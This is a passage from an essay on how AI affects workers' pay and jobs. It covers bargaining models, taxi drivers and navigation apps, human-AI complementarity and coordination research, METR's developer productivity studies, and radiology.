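- *n* is the total number of workers for each skilled worker. Suppose it is 3, so two workers lack the skill for every one who has it.

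Before AI, a skilled worker makes 1 unit in two hours. That worker could earn 0.6 elsewhere, so the firm pays between 0.6 and 1, depending on who bargains better. Sharing the tasks between a skilled and an unskilled worker doesn't help, because the pair would make 1.2 units, no more than they could earn working for themselves.

When AI takes over the skilled task, everyone can spend both hours on the common one. Each worker then produces 1.2 units, of which 0.36 pays for the AI and 0.84 is left. The most the sector can pay its workers is

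2*n*(1 − *b*)(1 − *c*) = 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 2.52

Before, it could pay at most 1. But this comparison overstates the gain, because two of the three workers were already earning 0.6 each elsewhere. The table includes those earnings.

| | Before AI | With AI, if workers get all that is left after its cost | With AI, if workers get only what they could earn elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled worker | 0.6 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
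| Each of the other two | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.6 |
| All three together | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.52 | 1.8 |

At best, each unskilled worker gains 0.24. A skilled worker who used to get the full 1 loses 0.16, while one who used to get less than 0.84 gains. Together, the three workers gain between 0.32 and 0.72, and their pay becomes equal.

If every worker is skilled, *n* is 1 and the formula gives 0.84. Workers who had earned the full 1 would lose, and nobody else would be waiting to enter the job. Agrawal and colleagues point out that firms wouldn't adopt AI then, because they and their workers would have less to share, but firms could still threaten to adopt it. A firm that used AI and paid workers 0.6 would keep 0.24, so it could refuse to pay a skilled worker more than 0.76. AI can therefore weaken workers' bargaining power even if no firm adopts it, which supports Brynjolfsson's argument.

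### What the gain depends on

Agrawal and colleagues leave out bargaining to keep the model simple. The figure of 2.52 depends on firms competing for workers until pay takes up everything left after the cost of AI. They acknowledge that AI's owners might have enough market power to take the gain instead. In this example, the owners could take all of it by raising the price of AI from 0.3 to 0.5, since workers would then earn 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 an hour, the same as elsewhere.

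The model also keeps the product's price fixed, even though output rises from 1 unit to 3.6. If the extra output lowered the price by more than about 29%, the unskilled workers would do better to stay self-employed. If the price did not fall, a skilled worker doing the whole job would still make 1 unit, more than the 0.84 left when using AI, so firms would have a reason to keep paying for the skill. Skilled workers lose their premium only if the whole sector switches to AI or the price falls.

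Most importantly, AI in the model leaves the common task to people. If machines could do that task too, the sector would need no workers, and if they could also do the work people turn to instead, *w* would fall. The model shows that copying one skill doesn't have to hurt most workers, but it doesn't cover Brynjolfsson's worry about machines that copy every skill.

### Taxi drivers and navigation apps

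Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass the Knowledge, a test on the city's streets. Most studied for three or four years. Now anyone with a phone can use an app to find a good route for free. In the model's terms, navigation is the skilled task and driving is the common one. Companies such as Uber combined navigation apps with online booking so that far more people could do the job.

In the week ending 27 April 2025, London had 16,653 licensed taxi drivers and 105,734 licensed private hire drivers, who don't need the Knowledge, according to TfL's *Licensing information* (2025). TaxiPoint's *London's taxi industry continues slow decline in numbers* (2025) reports that the number of taxi drivers has fallen for about fifteen years. Navigation apps are only part of the explanation, because London already had tens of thousands of minicab drivers before the apps arrived. The law still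 protects part of the taxi trade, since only taxis may pick up passengers who hail them in the street.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) count about 289,000 taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. (Their main text gives a rise of about 60%, which doesn't match these counts.) Meanwhile, drivers' average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the average for all workers. On either figure, drivers' combined earnings grew faster than the average worker's, while the typical driver fell further behind. That is roughly what the model predicts, although ride-hailing also let drivers avoid buying a taxi medallion, a licence that some cities issued in limited numbers.

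The newcomers presumably preferred driving to their other options, and the losses fell mainly on people who had spent years or a lot of money getting into the trade. Driverless taxis now threaten both groups, because they take over the driving as well.

### Which part of the job the machine takes

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, tested a similar idea on 303 American occupations. They compared job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find tasks that had disappeared, and judged how much expertise each task needed by how specialised the words describing it were. In occupations that lost expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment to rise, relative to other occupations. The opposite tended to happen in occupations that lost simple tasks.

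For example, computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks and left them with the harder problems. Between 1980 and 2018, these clerks' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17, while their number fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. Inventory clerks lost the harder work of tracking and pricing to computers and kept the work of counting and stocking shelves. Over the same period, their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43, while their number rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million. Autor and Thompson think the number of accounting clerks fell because fewer people were qualified for the job, though they acknowledge that employers may have needed fewer of them.

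The same task can be expert work in one job and a chore in another. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of proofreading, which is a chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. A program that proofreads as well as a person could therefore free the professor for more valuable work but reduce the assistant's pay.

*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2026) estimates how much AI might change wages across the American economy. Besides automation and augmentation, it includes "simplification", which makes a task easy enough for less skilled people to do well. In the middle scenario, the ratio of high earners' wages to low earners' wages (the 90th and 10th percentiles) falls by 24%, mainly because of simplification, and average wages rise by 28%. However, less skilled workers have been slower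 to take up AI. When Althoff and Reichardt include the costs of adopting it, the ratio falls by 15% and average wages rise by only 0.3%. These projections rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do, but they suggest that AI could narrow the pay gap without raising average wages much.

### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds and conclude that only one is clearly pro-worker.

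| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Effect on workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes people better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | Unclear: they produce more, but its price may fall |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes a machine better at what it already does | A faster cable stripper | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Automating | Moves a task from people to machines | A robot that installs cables | Devalues the skill it replaces |
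| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert people do experts' tasks | A blood-oxygen meter that a medical technician can use | Helps newcomers but may hurt experts |
| Task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Raises demand for skilled people |

They illustrate the differences with three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The Automator uses cameras and sensors to guide someone with no special training through a repair. Airlines would no longer need to pay for expertise, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The Assistant suggests tests and fills in paperwork, but a trained mechanic still makes the decisions. It would help mechanics deal with rare faults, though it would also let beginners compete with experienced colleagues. Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft.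 Hardly anyone does that job yet, so the newcomers wouldn't reduce the value of anyone else's skill.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that task-creating technology is the only kind that is clearly good for workers, because pay depends on how scarce a skill is as well as how useful it is. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the controllers earn about three and a half times as much, because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. A task-creating technology creates demand for a skill that few people have yet.

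Even so, they go too far in saying that such technologies create only winners. The car created jobs for mechanics but put farriers and stable hands out of work. And new jobs don't always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. Acemoglu and colleagues regard these as closer to "more work" than "new work", because the skills they needed were common or easy to learn. So the category they favour looks good partly because jobs that don't need scarce skills aren't counted.

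### Is "pro-worker" a useful category?

The economist Joshua Gans, who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, replied that he doesn't know what "pro-worker" AI is. He sees a paradox in the definition, because expanding workers' abilities usually makes those abilities less scarce and therefore less valuable. His main example is teaching, which gives people skills that others already have. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Universal schooling removed their advantage, yet nobody says it was bad for workers.

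A skill can become both more common and more valuable if demand for it grows faster than supply, so this isn't strictly a contradiction. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that technologies outside their definition can still be desirable. But Gans is right that the definition hides a choice between favoring workers who already have a skill and favoring those who could acquire it. A tool that lets nurses diagnose illnesses may lower doctors' pay and raise nurses', and calling it "ambiguous" doesn't help anyone decide whether to build it.

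Gans also argues that nobody can reliably predict which category a tool will end up in. A teaching assistant program might let good teachers do more, or it might let less qualified people replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a similar problem themselves. One app gives cleaners advice on their tasks and checks the results, while another directs and monitors Amazon's delivery drivers. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology and differ in what their designers intended.

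Gonçalves applies this doubt to the whole distinction between automation and augmentation, which he calls vague and "empirically undertested". Knitting frames augmented their operators by letting each produce far more cloth, but they also took away other textile workers' livelihoods. Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation is Amazon's reinvention of the bookshop, and Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. He adds that it isn't clear whether the machines in Amazon's warehouses augment the people or the other way around.

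The patent study by Autor, Chin and colleagues tested the distinction between automating and augmenting work, so the criticism that the distinction is vague is stronger than the criticism that it is untested. Because a patent in that study could count as both, the distinction can show a pattern across thousands of inventions and still be a poor guide to how one machine will affect one group of workers.

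### How much a machine's likeness to people reveals

Like the power loom, the automatic telephone switch replaced people without much resembling them. It nearly eliminated the job of telephone operator, which had once employed more than 200,000 Americans. Agrawal and colleagues argue that computers and the internet mostly did things no person could do, yet helped highly educated workers most and reduced demand for workers in the middle, such as clerks. Machine translation, by contrast, copies a human skill. It threatens translators, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it also increased eBay sellers' exports by 17.5%.

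Giving AI a more human-like pattern of abilities can even raise the value of people's work. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) models a firm in which AI tries each problem first and passes its failures to a person. Solving a problem takes two kinds of knowledge, and the AI is better at one while the person is better at the other. Suppose the AI passes on 100 problems and the person can solve 40 of them. If the AI improves at the kind of knowledge the person is better at, it might solve 10 of those 40 itself, along with 35 of the 60 that the person couldn't solve. It would then pass on 55 problems, of which the person could solve 30. The person's success rate would rise from 40% to about 55%, so each hour of their work would be worth more, provided there were enough problems to fill the day.

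The effect reverses if the AI mostly takes over problems the person could have solved. It also reverses if the person can build fully on the AI's partial solutions, because together they could already solve every problem the improved AI takes over.

Level of ability matters most for jobs among the four senses of "human-like", since an employer can't replace a worker with a machine that does the work badly. Similar inner workings matter much less. Navigation apms find routes differently from taxi drivers, but they still made the drivers' knowledge less valuable. Human-like behaviour matters where customers want to feel they are dealing with a person. The source of training affects who holds power, because a firm that trains AI on its own experts' work can end up owning what only those experts used to know.

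A machine's ability at one task is a poor predictor of whether workers will gain or lose, because that also depends on which tasks remain, how many other people can do them, how much more customers buy when the price falls, and who owns the machine. The breadth of its abilities is more informative. People who use navigation apps still do the driving. A machine that could also drive, and do whatever other work drivers might turn to, would leave them with little bargaining power. Brynjolfsson's warning is most convincing for machines of that kind.

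## Does a good partner for people need to think like them?

A machine that can do only part of a job has to work with the person who does the rest. If it makes different mistakes from that person, each can correct the other, which is a reason to want a machine that thinks differently. But the person also has to anticipate what the machine will do and judge when to trust it, and both may be easier if it thinks like a person.

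### Why different mistakes help

Suppose two judges each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, they are both right on 64% of the questions, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on the other 32%. If they then resolve every disagreement correctly, they end up right 96% of the time. If their errors are identical, they never disagree, so they catch none of their errors and stay at 80%.

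When judges make different errors, their disagreements show which questions to check, but the gain depends on somebody working out who is right. If the judges settled these disagreements by tossing a coin, they would be right on 64% of the questions plus half of the 32% on which they disagree, which is 80% again.

A less accurate partner can sometimes offer more. The table pairs a person who is right 80% of the time with four possible machines.

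| The machine's errors | Machine is right | They disagree | Team is right, if it settles every disagreement correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to the person's | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Independent of the person's | 80% | 32% | 96% |
| Only on questions the person also gets wrong | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Independent of the person's | 70% | 38% | 94% |

The 70% machine could lead to a better result than the 90% one, but the person would have almost four times as many disagreements to check. If checking is slow or unreliable, accepting every answer from the 90% machine may well be the better choice.

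### Ideas that scientists would miss

In the 1980s the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, a circulation problem, to thick blood, while another showed that fish oil thins blood. Hardly anyone read both groups. Swanson suggested that fish oil might relieve the disorder, and a later trial supported the idea.

Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, built a system that searches for such gaps. It maps which scientists have written about which materials and properties. If the shortest path from a property to a material through papers and their authors is long, scientists are unlikely to connect the two soon. A separate program estimates from the wording of past papers whether the material might really have the property. The system ranks each material by

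*βA* + (1 − |*β*|)*P*

where *A* is the material's distance from the scientists who study the property and *P* is its plausibility. A negative *β* makes the system imitate scientists and a positive one makes it avoid them. At 0 it considers only plausibility.

Sourati and Evans gave the system papers published before 2001 and had it propose materials with three energy-related properties and drugs for 400 diseases. For Covid-19, they used papers from before 2020. At higher values of *β*, scientists later published fewer of the proposals and usually took longer to reach the ones they did publish.

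Most of the unusual proposals had not been tested, so Sourati and Evans judged them by simulations and other theoretical scores, which they could obtain for 178 of the 404 properties and diseases. Average scores held up until *β* reached about 0.4, and at moderate values they were often higher than those of the discoveries scientists had published. The best balance was usually at a *β* of 0.2 to 0.3. This is good evidence that scientists crowd together and leave plausible ideas unexplored, but weaker evidence that the ideas work, because an idea that scores well can still fail in the laboratory.

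The system also had to model what scientists would do in order to avoid doing the same. In *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023), the same two researchers used a similar map to predict which drugs scientists would test against Covid-19. Within a year, 36% to 38% of the predicted drugs were in clinical trials, compared with 10% for a program that used only the content of the papers. So a machine can predict people well and then use the predictions either to follow them or to do something else.

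### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls an AI system a "cultural alien" if its ideas are unfamiliar but scientists can understand them, and a "cognitive alien" if scientists can't understand them. People can learn from a cultural alien, but they would have to accept everything from a cognitive alien on trust.

AlphaZero learned chess without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in its network that were associated with particular plans. They kept only patterns that contained something missing from human games and that another AI program could learn from examples. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern and used them as puzzles.

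Four leading grandmasters each tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied the lines of play AlphaZero chose for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. In one position, AlphaZero planned to advance a pawn near its own king, which players usually avoid because it exposes the king. The grandmaster who studied the position called the plan "not natural" but could explain what it achieved.

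The study is small and had no comparison group practising without AlphaZero's help, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or easier puzzles. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. An answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move, and grandmasters sometimes mentioned that move in their notes but played another. Still, the players' comments suggest that people can understand at least some of AlphaZero's ideas.

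### Learning to cook with people

Self-play has problems when partners act at the same time, because they can't spend an hour studying a strange move the way a chess player can.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small games to show how other players' mistakes affect a machine that plans for perfect play. In the competitive game, the machine plans for a score of 3, assuming its opponent will make the best reply, and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. A self-play agent can therefore beat people at Go without understanding them, because their mistakes only help it. In the cooperative game, the machine plans for a score of 8, assuming its partner will help reach it, but they both get 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

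The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a small kitchen and score by delivering onion soup. They recorded people playing together, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent by trial and error with the imitator as its partner. Sixty people each played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitator did better than self-play agents in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In one kitchen, self-play agents used only one of the two pots and would wait beside it while the person filled the other.

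Agents benefited most from being prepared for what people do. The successful agent had trained with a model of people but did not imitate them. In simulations, an agent that did imitate people usually did better than the self-play agents but worse than the agent that had learned to work with it.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) then showed, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, that an agent could learn to work with people without any human data. They trained 32 self-play agents and saved a copy of each at the start, middle and end of its training. They then trained a new agent to work with all of these copies, including the incompetent early ones. In games with 114 people, this agent's teams delivered more soup than those of an agent trained with a model that imitated people, and people preferred it as a partner. In tests with a simulated person, leaving the earlier copies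 out of training cut deliveries from 10.6 to 4.7.

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded in *OvercookedV2* that most failures in the original game happened because agents reached situations they hadn't met in training. The human imitator may therefore have helped in 2019 largely because it was unpredictable rather than because it was human-like. Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation but thought it unlikely.

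The latest results also support varied training. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens in training. In games with 73 people, their agent scored higher than five others, four of which had trained in the same kitchens used for the test. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating. But none of the six agents had learned from human play, so the experiment doesn't show whether human data would have helped.

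Training partners also need to differ in what they want. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a player who dislikes onions and wants to make only tomato soup. An agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method added onions anyway, making a soup worth nothing. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but they had all been trained to maximise the same score.

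### Habits that a machine can't guess

Some human conventions are arbitrary, like driving on the left, so an AI that practices alone can't discover which ones people have chosen. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another a limited number of hints. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned together to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a code that works well but only with a partner who knows it.

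The board game Diplomacy has the same problem on a larger scale. Seven players compete for territory, but they need allies to get far. In 2021 researchers at Meta trained an agent to play the version without messages, entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a purely competitive two-player variant. In the seven-player game, its strategy didn't fit with those of agents that had first learned from human games.

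The researchers then changed the training so that the agent still learned by self-play but lost points for straying too far from moves people would make. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of this agent, called Diplodocus, scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. Human data made the agent stronger, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned Go without any. Diplodocus needed the data because its success depended on what the other players would accept.

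By 2026, agents could learn some conventions from a written description. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games. The models could improve a program only by having it play with copies of itself. The researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In one kitchen from *OvercookedV2*, ordinary self-play agents scored 154 with their own copies but −55 with agents trained separately. Programs by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 138 with their own copies and 137 with programs from other runs.

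The models saw no human games in this process, but they had learned from human text. That may have given them a shared sense of the obvious thing to do, though the experiment can't confirm it. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues also gave them a written account of conventions that human players use. The resulting programs worked better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier methods did. All these partners were programs, so the results still need testing with people.

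### When to accept a machine's advice

In many jobs the machine makes a recommendation and a person decides. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) showing that maximizing an AI system's accuracy can make the human-AI team perform worse, because people struggle to predict when a complex system will be wrong.

A less accurate AI system can make a better partner if people can tell when it is likely to be wrong. For example, suppose a doctor reads 85% of scans correctly. System A is right on 90% of them, but its errors follow no pattern the doctor can see. System B is right on 99% of one kind of scan and 75% of another equally common kind, or 87% overall. With A, the doctor can do no better than accept every answer, for a result of 90%. With B, the doctor can accept its answers on the first kind and read the second kind without it, still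 at 85%, for a result of 92%.

For this to work, System B only has to make its weak spots easy to recognise, for instance by giving a reliable measure of its confidence. It doesn't have to reason like a doctor. Human-like errors might also be easy to recognise, since a doctor would expect mistakes on scans that look difficult, but then the system would tend to fail where the doctor also needs help.

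In practice, teams of people and AI often fail to rely on whichever has the better judgment. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. Teams tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and lose when the AI was better. One would expect this if people can't reliably tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

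The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to decide something, such as whether a review was fake. Tasks where they created something, such as a piece of writing, went better on average, but these made up only about a tenth of the results, too few to be sure of a gain. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, blames the failures partly on people trusting algorithms too much or too little. People writing a text can also keep the good parts of a draft and discard the rest, which they can't do with a yes-or-no decision.

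How people use AI also matters. Kulveit and colleagues cite an experiment in which non-experts' work came closer in quality to experts' when a language model commented on it. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to it.

### Do people still add anything?

The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues collected date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a lot since then. A newer test, *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), gave 45 programmers, all students or recent graduates, realistic coding tasks with vague requirements, diagrams to interpret or poorly documented old code. Each programmer did two tasks alone and two with an AI assistant.

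| Who did the tasks | All tasks solved | Hard tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (Claude Sonnet 4) | 0.67% | 0% |
| People alone | 18.89% | 6.7% |
| People with AI | 31.11% | 23.3% |

People working with AI did better than either did alone, and the AI helped with more than typing out code. About half of the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI suggested.

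However, Luo and colleagues built the tasks so that AI would fail, rejecting any type of task that the leading models of July 2025 could solve more than 10% of the time. The test therefore shows that people and AI can make up for each other's weaknesses on such tasks, but not how common those tasks are. Luo and colleagues expect better models to solve some of them without help.

People can add something even to the strongest systems of late 2026, as Alpöge did when he steered Claude towards its proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But this is a single case, and he was an expert. For tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check, it would be unwise to assume that adding a person improves the result.

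Chess shows that a partnership between people and computers can stop being useful. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, Garry Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player uses a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters, because they were better at directing their programs. Many people took this as a model for future work. But the programs kept improving, and by the late 2010s a person who overruled one usually made the move worse. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

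The two judges show why this happens even if people and machines continue to make different mistakes. Suppose the person is still right 80% of the time, but the machine is now right 99% of the time, with independent errors. They disagree on about a fifth of the questions, and the person is right in only one in 26 of those cases. If the team could always identify those cases, its accuracy would rise to 99.8%, but a person who overrules the machine on a hunch will nearly always be wrong.

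Grandmasters still learn from chess programs, so a machine that no longer needs a partner can still be a good teacher. Unlike chess, though, most work has no fixed goal. For example, an agent that cooks well still can't make the right soup without information about which one its partner wants.

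## What has AI done to output and jobs so far?

AI has now been in ordinary workplaces for several years, and researchers have measured how much more people produce with it and whether employers still hire them. Nearly all of these studies compare people who have AI with people who don't, or one way of using it with another. Most of today's systems learned from human examples, and these comparisons can't show whether a less human-like design would have done better.

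### Copying the best agents in a call centre

A machine can copy some workers to help others. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions by typed chat for an American software company. A chat took about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong.

The agents' assistant was a version of GPT-3, an early language model, further trained on the company's past chats. Its developers labelled the chats by result, such as whether the agent had solved the problem, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant could therefore pick up habits that nobody had written down, such as when to ask another question before offering a fix. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only the agent saw the suggestions, and agents followed about 38% of them.

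The company could train only a few people at a time, so members of the same team got the assistant in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who didn't yet have the assistant. Agents who got it were solving 2.0 problems an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never got it, so a simple comparison of the two groups would have been misleading. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found that the assistant added 0.3 problems an hour, a gain of 15%.

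The least skilled fifth of agents solved 36% more problems per hour with the assistant. The most skilled fifth solved no more than before, and their success rates and customer ratings fell slightly. New agents with the assistant did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

One would expect this pattern if the assistant mainly spread the best agents' methods, because those agents would have little to learn from it. Less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. When the software failed, agents who had used it for a few months and had tended to follow its advice still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. Such failures were rare, so that estimate is rough, but it suggests that agents learned from the assistant as well as relying on it.

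The assistant learns from the top agents' chats, which could be a problem for later versions. These agents followed more of its suggestions over time, even though their work got slightly worse. If they stop thinking of new answers, the assistant will have nothing new to copy. The researchers saw no decline in the assistant during the study. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt top performers' routines.

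So an assistant that copied a skill helped the workers who lacked it, at least while they kept their jobs. The call-centre study has no data on pay or hiring. It also compared the assistant only with having no assistant, not with a system that had found its own ways to solve customers' problems. Such a system might have taught the experts something too, as AlphaZero did with grandmasters.

### Experienced programmers

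The best evidence on skilled programmers comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI on.

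They expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken 19% longer. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had forecast a cut of nearly 40%.

The setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers already knew them well. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so they spent time reading and fixing code they threw away. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming that AI would slow down other programmers, or that later models would have the same effect.

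METR has since tried several other ways to measure the effect. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the estimates are.

| When | Who | What METR compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Tasks with and without AI | 19% more time with AI (2% to 39% more) |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Tasks with and without AI | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
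| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | Tasks with and without AI | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| January 2026 | 7 METR technical staff | Work done with AI and an estimate of the time it would have taken without | 1.5 to 13 times faster on those tasks |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers | Their own work and their guess at what they would have done without AI | Median of 3 times the speed, but 1.4 to 2 times the value |
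| November 2026 | People speeding up a program that trains AI | A newer and an older AI model | 1.8 times faster with the newer one |

Both estimates from the second trial are compatible with no effect, but METR (2026) thinks they are probably too low. By then many developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some developers ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken.

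The larger figures in the table are probably too high. METR's (2026) analysis of its own staff treats the time savings as a soft upper limit on the real benefit, because people choose to use AI where it helps most. METR's (2026) survey asked about speed and value separately for a similar reason. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of data in an hour instead of a week, but if the display hardly matters to the project, the researcher hasn't produced a week's worth of value. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had misjudged their gains from AI in 2025.

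The latest study, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids some of these problems by giving everyone the same task. Each person had eight hours and a randomly assigned Anthropic model, either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. Researchers could test the effect of human likeness in the same way, by assigning people either a human-like system or a less human-like one of similar ability.

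Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to a proportional increase in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI tools increased developers' coding activity by up to 180%. But the developers started only 50% more projects and released 30% more software, and downloads and reviews did not rise in line with the number of apps. People still had to do much of the work that comes after the code. If coding had been a little over a third of the work, making it 2.8 times as fast while everything else took as long as before would increase releases by about 30%.

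METR found a larger effect at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Their estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how they analysed the test results, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence they thought most informative. Still, the estimate suggests that AI has begun to affect research results as well as the amount of code.

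### Radiologists and Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten.

Machines have since become good at parts of this work. In a Swedish trial of breast screening, Kristina Lång and colleagues randomly assigned about 80,000 women to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to one in which an AI system decided whether each scan needed one reader or two. In 2023 they reported that radiologists did 44% less reading with the AI system and found at least as many cancers, though at least one radiologist still read every scan.

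The radiology profession has grown. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Also in 2025, Deena Mousa wrote in the magazine Works in Progress that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology were offering a record 1,208 places.

One reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2013 study of radiologists in Vancouver found that they spent about 36% of their time on reading scans. They also decide which scan a patient needs, advise other doctors, teach, and perform procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour. If machines did all the reading and radiologists spent the time on their other work, each could handle 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56, times as many patients. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists unless demand rose by at least 56%.

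Machines haven't taken over all the reading of scans, and demand for scans has risen as populations age. Many systems look for a single condition, and they can do worse at hospitals whose scanners or patients differ from those in their training data. Hospitals also need someone to take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. The years since 2016 show that a machine can match people at a job's best-known task without reducing their numbers, but not what would happen if it also wrote the reports and advised the other doctors.

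### The wider economy in 2026

Only a minority of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau surveys, though the share is well above average in the information sector, which includes publishers and software companies. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, only 39% of respondents said AI had affected their company's operating profit. But profit is a poor measure of AI's benefit, because competition may force companies to pass the savings on to customers.

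Official figures show that American productivity growth has picked up, but AI is only one possible reason. In an interview reposted in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson said that labour productivity outside farming was growing at over 2% a year, its best sustained run since the boom of the late 1990s. He believes the gains from AI are starting to appear several years after the investment, as happened with earlier technologies. Growth of 2% is faster than the roughly 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, but it is only about the average since the Second World War.

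The early gains workers reported were too small to stand out in national figures. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a study of eleven occupations in Denmark in 2024, in which chatbot users reported saving about 2.8% of their working hours. If half of all workers saved that much and spent the time working just as productively, output per hour would rise by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which normal fluctuations could easily hide. Today's models can do far more than those of 2024, so the Danish figure is probably out of date.

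### Fewer jobs for young people
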